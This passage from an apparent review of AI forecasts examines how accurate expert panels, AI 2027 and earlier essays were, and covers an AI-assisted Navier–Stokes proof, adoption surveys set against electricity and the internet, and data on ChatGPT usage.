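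Another criticism concerned the wording of a question about general AI progress. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. But the panelists had answered a different question, about what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. The blogger titotal explained why the two answers can differ. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The panelist should then answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

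Nobody knows how many panelists made this calculation. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and the institute's first draft described it in two different ways, both wrong. The institute corrected the text but defended the question, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid but will be able to count the panel's votes. It also said, fairly, that its main findings didn't depend on this question. The 23% is still best left out of any argument about what experts believe.

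Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until about 2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no option to choose, and reading that scenario may have raised everyone's expectations.

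### Forecasts that were too bold

One of company leaders' famous misses, listed in the AI Forecast Ledger, is Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd suggests a rough correction for such statements. Over the past 18 months, when a leader said something would happen within six months, it usually happened within six to eighteen months.

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a change that takes twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months, and at 75% it would take sixteen.

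These grades depend on some debatable choices. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75% in February, and the median prediction was at 84%. The time horizons of coding models were slightly ahead of the trajectory the forecasters had meant to publish. But the graph they did publish contained an error, and the models were at only 66% of the pace it showed. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

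AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI was also speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now think this gap is mainly because they overestimated the effect at the start of 2025. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the one that early agents would struggle to attract users.

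*AI 2027* was still closer than most forecasts, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate he reviewed. On FrontierMath, progress was more than four times as fast as the median panel expert expected, a much larger error than the scenario's. That is only one benchmark, though, and the experts did unusually badly on it. *AI 2027* described the path that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely, but their median dates were later.

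Some forecasts that sounded bold turned out well. In 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark.

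### The mathematics forecasts

The largest error concerned research mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Another was whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time.

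The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about problems of this kind in a series of large surveys, described in its *FAQ*. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023 the median answer for when AI would solve long-standing problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem" was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd gives their median as about 2054, so the expected date moved slightly later during a year of rapid progress.

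The table sets these answers beside later ones.

| Who answered | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | median about 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| 230 Metaculus forecasters | November 2025 | 38% that AI would solve the next one |
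| 17 Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | median December 2035 |

The questions differed. The panel counted AI that "substantially" assisted people, while the forecasters in the last row answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The 38% has no date because the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked who would solve the next problem, not when, in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

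LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that, of 277 experts who answered the panel's question, a quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. They also pointed out that mathematicians can check a proof with certainty, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics.

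Those with low forecasts cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. One mathematician contrasted the problems with Olympiad questions, which gifted teenagers work on for an afternoon and which known methods can solve. Others argued that language models match patterns and would need an entirely new design to produce deep new ideas. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted great progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

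A year after the panel answered, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth force acts on it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones. About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first solved a related problem about fluids without friction. The researchers then concentrated on Navier–Stokes with a group of roughly 10,000 agents, which found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI published both versions on 8 September.

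OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The central method came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed, but only with a force that wasn't smooth enough to qualify for the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calling these two the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also stresses that mathematicians and AI models worked together. The AI's contribution easily meets any ordinary meaning of "substantially assist", though people could still argue about whether it worked independently.

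### Was the panel's 10% wrong?

The panel's 10% forecast for 2027 might still get an excellent score, even though it looks like a bad miss. The question resolves to "Yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports by the end of 2027 that AI found a solution or substantially helped people find one, and to "No" otherwise. The Clay Institute considers a problem solved only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. For a proof that first appeared in September 2026, the two years can't end before September 2028. OpenAI has also said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

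The panel's wording doesn't mention the prize, so the Clay Institute could settle the question earlier by reporting that AI has solved the problem. The experts' 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81 if the institute does this by the end of 2027, and 0.01 if it doesn't, even though the proof appeared well before the deadline.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he was pleased to find the rule because it let him put the chance almost at zero. For 2030, when the rule matters much less, he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. Hassabis's statement influenced that figure most, and Mayland treated the question partly as one of how far to trust Hassabis. He was right to take the statement seriously, since the proof came about twenty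 months later, although from a different company.

Many of the panel's low forecasters also cited the two-year rule. The 10% therefore combines the chance that AI would produce a solution with the chance that the Clay Institute would confirm it in time. The forecasts for 2030 and 2040 are better evidence of what experts thought AI could do. The experts' 20% for 2030 was clearly too low as a judgement about capability, and so was Todd's 7% for 2027, which he calls "woefully off". The AI researchers' median of 2054 was even less accurate, even though AI Impacts hadn't asked them about the Clay Institute's procedures.

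*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, warns that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting in general, and that small changes in the wording of a question produced substantially different answers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, too large a shift in one year for the answers to be precise estimates.

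### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd, who reviewed his own errors along with everyone else's, thinks he gave too much weight to an older, slower trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster rate would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. That was a reasonable hedge given a year of evidence, but the faster trend continued.

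The same problem appears in forecasts of time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour, and METR calculated that the best models' time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

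In the spring of 2026 the panel was still forecasting something close to the old trend. Its question used a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In October Todd judged that his forecast was on track.

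Extrapolating the trend would have served participants well in the 2022 tournament, but forecasters also have to decide where the trend starts. Lines fitted from 2019 and from 2024 can both pass through today's score and still differ by a factor of two within eight months.

Forecasters also assumed that tasks hard for people were far off for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved a Millennium problem. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that people choose a new feat to wait for as soon as AI achieves the last one. How hard tasks are for people is a poor guide to the order in which AI will master them. A Millennium problem can take up a mathematician's whole career, but a company can run many agents at once. Ten thousand agents working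 for 88 hours would put in about a century of continuous work, though an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

Specialists had been getting closer to solving the Navier–Stokes problem since 2013, when two mathematicians found strong evidence that a simpler kind of fluid could reach infinite speed inside a cylinder. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed a fluid could do this under the Navier–Stokes equations. The usual base rate didn't reflect this progress because it treated all the Millennium problems as equally far from a solution. Mayland estimated that the problems had been around for about a hundred years on average, and people had solved only one of the seven. By 2025 the right specialists might have known that Navier–Stokes was within reach, but most AI researchers would have had no reason to know it.

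Todd was cautious for a more technical reason: he suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That was a sensible concern in 2025, and benchmarks alone couldn't have settled it.

Another mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees a two-point gain and expects the next gain to be about the same.

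The doubling can't go on forever, because no score can exceed 100%. A common way to allow for this is to use the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one failed. At 50% the odds are 1, and at 80% they are 4. The table starts at 2% and compares doubling the odds at every step with adding two percentage points.

| Steps | Adding two points | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
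| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 7 | 16% | 72% |
| 9 | 20% | 91% |

The two forecasts are the same after one step and 71 percentage points apart after nine. Each step doubles the odds, but most of the gain in percentage points comes in the middle of the range. From 80%, the next doubling adds only nine points. Real benchmarks don't follow this curve exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasts in the AI Digest survey implied that the odds would almost triple after o3, but the odds rose by only about two thirds.

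By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected his mistakes about the older trend and the shape of the curve, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But the correction gets harder to apply as models improve. A benchmark on which models already score 94% leaves little room to measure further progress, so forecasters have to switch to harder tests, which have only a short record to extrapolate from.

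## Is generative AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Models have improved faster than most forecasters expected, but people could still take decades to put them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly, while Andrew McAfee expects it to happen faster. They all agree that hundreds of millions of people can now try a new model soon after its release, but they disagree about what happens after that. The table compares their expectations.

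| | Narayanan and Kapoor | McAfee |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | almost instant | almost instant |
| Learning to use it well | slow, because habits change slowly | quick to start, because people use ordinary language |
| Reorganising work | usually slow, and hard to predict | quick by historical standards |
| Large economic effects | over decades | starting before 2030 |

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made the whole process slightly faster. The dispute is about how much faster, and whether heavy early use means reorganisation will follow soon.

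### The comparison with the personal computer and the internet

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI since August 2024. Their first report, the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that almost 40% of adults were using it, at work or at home, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about five years to reach that level and the personal computer about twelve. The economists counted from each technology's first mass-market product. They chose August 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM released its PC, April 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic, and November 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT was released.

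The lead is smaller at work, where it matters most for productivity. An early version of the economists' full paper found that generative AI had spread at work only as fast as the personal computer, while the published version, by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), found that it had spread faster. That conclusion isn't very secure, because it changed when the estimated share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week in late 2024 was revised from 23% to 27%.

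Deming suggested to the Harvard Gazette (2024) that people took up generative AI quickly because they already had computers and the internet. The comparison is therefore good evidence for McAfee's point about existing infrastructure, but it doesn't show that people or companies have become quicker to change how they work.

Growth has continued since the first survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% in late 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, or about two or three percentage points every quarter. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts the figure at 62% in May 2026 when personal use is included. The lab also notes that one of the three surveys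 it follows shows use at work falling, but the lab doesn't explain why.

New technologies seem to spread faster now than they used to, at least if they are consumer products, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* found a clear trend among household technologies, from electricity to the microwave oven. The time they took to reach 70% of American homes fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. If that trend had continued to 2022, a new technology would have needed about ten and a half years to reach 30%, but ChatGPT had weekly users equal to 30% of the American population after about two and a half. The trend covers only technologies that eventually reached 70% of homes, and it is measured in homes instead of people, but these problems seem too small to explain a fourfold difference.

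### Why surveys give such different figures

In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, also for Gallup, put the figures a year earlier at 45%, 23% and 10%, so daily use has grown fastest proportionally. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% had used AI, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

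All of these figures could be right. Suppose a town has nine cafés with ten staff each and a hospital with 910. Only the hospital uses AI. Of its staff, 300 use it at least occasionally, including 100 who use it every day. A survey of employers would find that 10% use AI. A survey of workers would find that 30% use it, or 10% if it counted only daily users. And 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

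*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from the end of 2025. The table's second row adds a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper.

| What the survey measured | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | firms (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | firms (Census Bureau) | 32% |
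| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | workers | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses language models | senior executives | 54% |
| Workers whose employer uses any AI | senior executives | 78% |

Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because of who is in each sample. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce and use AI the most. But weighting firms by their number of employees raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32% (second row). That is still 46 points below the 78% in the last row, which measures almost the same thing, so most of the gap between 18% and 78% must have other causes.

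Survey estimates of AI use probably depend partly on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which excludes an accountant who uses it to draft emails. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function. The share of manufacturers that reported using AI rose from about 5% to 12%, though their actual use did not change by a comparable amount. Allen suggests that firms may still take the question to mean serious use, and that executives may feel some pressure to say their company uses AI.

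A forecaster who overlooks these details can easily misread a trend. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart published in September 2025 that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies, from about 14% to 12%. After the survey adopted a broader question, the figure for the same group was about 30% in February 2026 and 40% in October. Because the question changed, nobody can say whether the dip was real, but it was a poor guide to the following year.

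Spending data do not depend on how a survey question is worded, but they have their own bias. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, twice the Census share. The data come from Ramp, which issues business credit cards, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters.

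### When did the clock start?

Measuring how fast generative AI has spread requires choosing a starting date. Most people count from ChatGPT's release in 2022. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017, and many researchers date the current era of AI from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

In the spring of 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, and Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. Electricity's spread is usually dated from 1882, when Edison's first power stations opened. Electric motors made up 5% of the capacity for driving machines in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 53% in 1919. If growth was steady between those years, motors reached 6.3% around 1900, after 18 years, and 45% around 1916, after 34 years.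 The last two columns of the table show how many times as long electricity took to reach the same percentages as generative AI.

| Start of the clock for AI | Years to spring 2026 | To reach 45% | To reach 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 13.5 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 3.8 times | 2 times |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 3.5 | 9.7 times | 5.1 times |

AI can therefore appear to be spreading ten times as fast as electricity or hardly any faster, depending on the measure. The last column gives the better comparison, because motor capacity and hours of use both measure how much people rely on a technology, while the 45% figure includes workers who rarely use AI. The comparison is still rough, because it covers electricity only in factories but AI in all kinds of work.

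Counting AI from 2012 but electricity from 1882 is unfair, however, because AlexNet was a technical advance and Edison's power stations were a commercial service. The equivalent for electricity would be something like the American patent on the electric motor in 1837. Counting from then, motors took about 63 years to reach 6.3%, almost five times as long as AI has taken since AlexNet and seven times as long as since the transformer.

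The comparison with the internet also depends on the starting dates. Counted from 2017, generative AI took seven years to reach 40% of adults, longer than the internet's five. But the internet's five years are counted from its commercial opening in 1995, and its predecessor ARPANET began in 1969. Epoch AI considers counting from the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and notes that this adds only about two years to generative AI's time. Generative AI would still be slightly ahead of the internet. It spread faster than all three older technologies if the starting dates mark the same kind of event, although the size of the lead varies a lot.

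### Trying a chatbot and reorganising work

Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because few people want to join an empty one, and Netflix charged for a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users, which suggests that much of the early growth came from curiosity.

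The slowdown didn't last. ChatGPT grew from 350 million users in December 2024 to 500 million in April 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. But the share of users who paid fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025, so most people were using the weaker free models.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about how much people use AI. In the slides for a talk, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming now track those hours every quarter. They ask workers how many days they used generative AI in the past week and roughly how long they used it on those days. The answers come in ranges, such as more than four hours a day, so the economists calculate the lowest and highest possible totals and report the midpoint.

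The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI for 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, 6.3% is about two and a half hours for the average worker, or an average of almost six and a half hours for the 39% who had used it that week. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%.

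Six and a half hours a week is far more than trying out a chatbot, so the objection no longer holds for regular users. But most of the 54% growth in total assisted hours came from new users. The share of workers who had used AI in the past week grew by 39% over the same period, so hours per user rose by only about a tenth. If companies were rebuilding jobs around AI on a large scale, hours per user should have risen faster.

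Measuring use in hours might miss some of the growth in use. An agent can work through a long task while its user does something else, and the user could reasonably report that as ten minutes of use. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user plausibly grew more than tenfold in 2024, although longer answers may account for part of that.

The more direct evidence also suggests that little reorganisation has happened so far. In a Gallup survey, 14% of employees whose organisations had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. About half of all employees say their organisation has adopted AI, so that is around 7% of all employees. Senior managers would have to lead any reorganisation, but they use AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, according to a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries (Yotzov,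 Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to a St. Louis Fed summary of the research. But less than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Many workers therefore do the same job as an AI user without using AI themselves, which would be unlikely if employers had redesigned the job around it.

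The surveys show that people have taken up generative AI unusually quickly, but they are weak evidence about how long companies will take to reorganise around it. They don't refute McAfee, who said in 2024 that work on rethinking whole organisations was only just starting. ChatGPT is now about four years old, and in 1886, four years after Edison's first power stations opened, almost no factory had reorganised around electric motors.

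### Forecasts of revenue and of AI-assisted work

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by more than they underestimated most benchmark scores. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

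Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent predicted 3.4 times the survey's figure, and 3.4 times the correct one would have been about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains perhaps 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

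The same people overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. So they weren't too cautious about everything to do with AI.

Forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. According to Todd, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which was too bold about many things, put its largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

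AI revenue is a poor measure of how many people use AI. It grew almost fivefold in 2025, while the share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs grew by less than a third. Some of the difference comes from customers in other countries and from personal subscriptions, but much of it must come from customers who spend far more than before. Allen suggests that a few fields, such as software engineering, could use enough AI to justify the industry's investments. In that case, revenue could keep beating forecasts even if most offices change little.

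The panel also forecast what share of work tasks would be AI-assisted by the end of 2025. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4%, and the result was 5.7%. That figure probably comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's series for work hours, which it fits. The forecasters may have had the same trouble with old data as the AI Digest respondents. The early version of the economists' paper put the share of work hours at 1 to 5% in late 2024, and the published version raised the upper end to 7%.

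Todd expects 12% by 2027 and thinks this forecast could still be on track. The share grew by about half between late 2024 and the spring of 2026. If it grows by half again over the next year and a half, it will be a little under 10% at the end of 2027, so growth would have to speed up to reach Todd's 12%.

Businesses have predicted their own use of AI more accurately. Early in 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI by the summer, and roughly that share were. The following winter, their answers implied that 22% would be using it within six months. The share was 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 24.6% by early October, so it probably passed 22% in the summer, roughly on time. Managers know what they are about to buy, but their answers are little help in forecasting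 ten years ahead.

### What would settle the dispute

To find out which of the two views is right, economists would need to follow the same firms for years and record whether they changed their procedures, staffing and training because of AI. Nobody tracked factories this way during electrification, so historians can only infer when most of them reorganised. More surveys of how many people use AI won't settle the question, since both views are consistent with rapid uptake.

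Since November 2025, the Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI in 15 functions, such as finance and customer service, and about changes to training and workflows. Forecasters on either side could use the answers to make testable predictions. One reasonable test would be whether, by the end of 2032, half of American workers work for an employer that has redesigned at least one main process around generative AI. That would be ten years after ChatGPT's release, whereas electric motors took 37 years to pass half of factory capacity. If the share were still below a tenth, McAfee's expectation of a quick reorganisation would be hard to defend. If it were well above half, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why the economic effects should still take decades.

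The test would work only if the Bureau kept its questions the same, but it has changed the main one twice within a year. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", explaining that this used to be called AI.

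## Did anyone foresee what people use chatbots for?

The inventors in Rosenberg's examples often misjudged how people would use their inventions. Chatbots offer a test of whether forecasters can do better. One forecaster described the chatbots of 2026 more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Most adoption surveys record little about what people ask AI to do, but OpenAI has published detailed statistics on the requests people send to ChatGPT.

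### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers personal accounts from ChatGPT's launch to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's economic researchers worked with academics, including David Deming, who also helps run the adoption surveys. They analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A language model sorted the messages by topic, whether they concerned work, and whether the user wanted an answer or advice ("asking"), finished work such as a draft or a program ("doing"), or neither ("expressing").

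Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. The largest topic was practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, puts it at 28.3%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. About two thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise work on existing text. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%.

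The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. People also sent more work messages, but the number of non-work messages grew faster.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a larger data set, version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals. It covers a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts. The table gives some of the results that Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

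| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Requests for information were about as common as writing, at roughly one in five, although Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that these requests had grown less than earlier figures suggested.

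Some of these changes probably came from new users rather than from existing users changing their habits. The share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39% in July 2024 to 31% in September 2026, while the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42% to 52%. Programmers may also have moved to specialised tools. The data leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and accounts that organisations manage, so OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use.

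People use ChatGPT at work for more than writing. Writing was the most common work task in the 2025 study, but Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that Americans now use it at work most often to make decisions, which account for about one in five work requests. These results don't show that decisions have replaced writing, because the first comes from grouping requests by topic and the second from grouping them by job activity. Someone who asks for help with a difficult email may be both writing and making a decision.

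### Why other data give a different picture

Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, including those unrelated to work. About 30% of ChatGPT messages concerned work, so even if all the programming messages were for work, they would make up about 14% of ChatGPT's work messages, less than half of Claude's share.

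Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the companies' customers. Anthropic competes mainly for businesses and programmers, while ChatGPT dominates among the general public. The companies also measure use differently. One counts conversations and the other counts messages, and a conversation may contain one message or fifty. A forecaster who had only Claude's figures would greatly overestimate how much the average chatbot user programs.

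Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides data that don't depend on either company's own analysis. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, volunteered by Americans. A language model chose the main subject of each conversation from a list of 28, and health was the most common, at 10.2%. When a model instead checked every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, the share was 22%. OpenAI includes health questions under practical guidance, so its main categories don't show what may be the most common single subject. The volunteers may differ from other users, especially in how willing they are to share private conversations.

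### A forecast from 2021

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. In early 2026 he reviewed the results in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, which is the main source for the grades below.

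| Year in the essay | What Kokotajlo described | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by December | Right |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
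| 2024 | The growth in chatbot users slows and the hype fades | ChatGPT had 350 million users by December and kept growing | Wrong |
| 2024–25 | Models write notes to themselves, and companies focus on letting them work longer before answering | "Thinking" models did this | Right |
| 2025 | Developers build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Agents arrived, but developers trained them on maths, coding and web research | Partly right |
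| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | They did | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants also play video games with their users | This would cost a lot and earn little | Wrong |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for help with things | Even more people do, and advice is the largest topic | Right |
| 2026 | Many people treat chatbots as friends | Some do | Too vague to grade |
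| 2026 | Chatbots describe their own feelings, while companies try to control what they say | Companies do shape the answers, in different ways | Partly right |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda surges and changes people's views | There was some, with no clear effect | Mostly wrong |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four political territories | It didn't | Wrong |

The essay's examples of ordinary use closely match the usage data. Kokotajlo imagined people asking whether to wear shorts that day and whether a cover letter sounded professional. OpenAI would count the first as practical guidance and the second as writing. His example of ordering toothpaste is a use of an agent. He was also right that assistants and chatbots would merge.

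Jonny Spicer independently assessed 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), and judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The table's total row lists 8 and 6, but its yearly rows add up to 9 and 7.) Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer also had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society.

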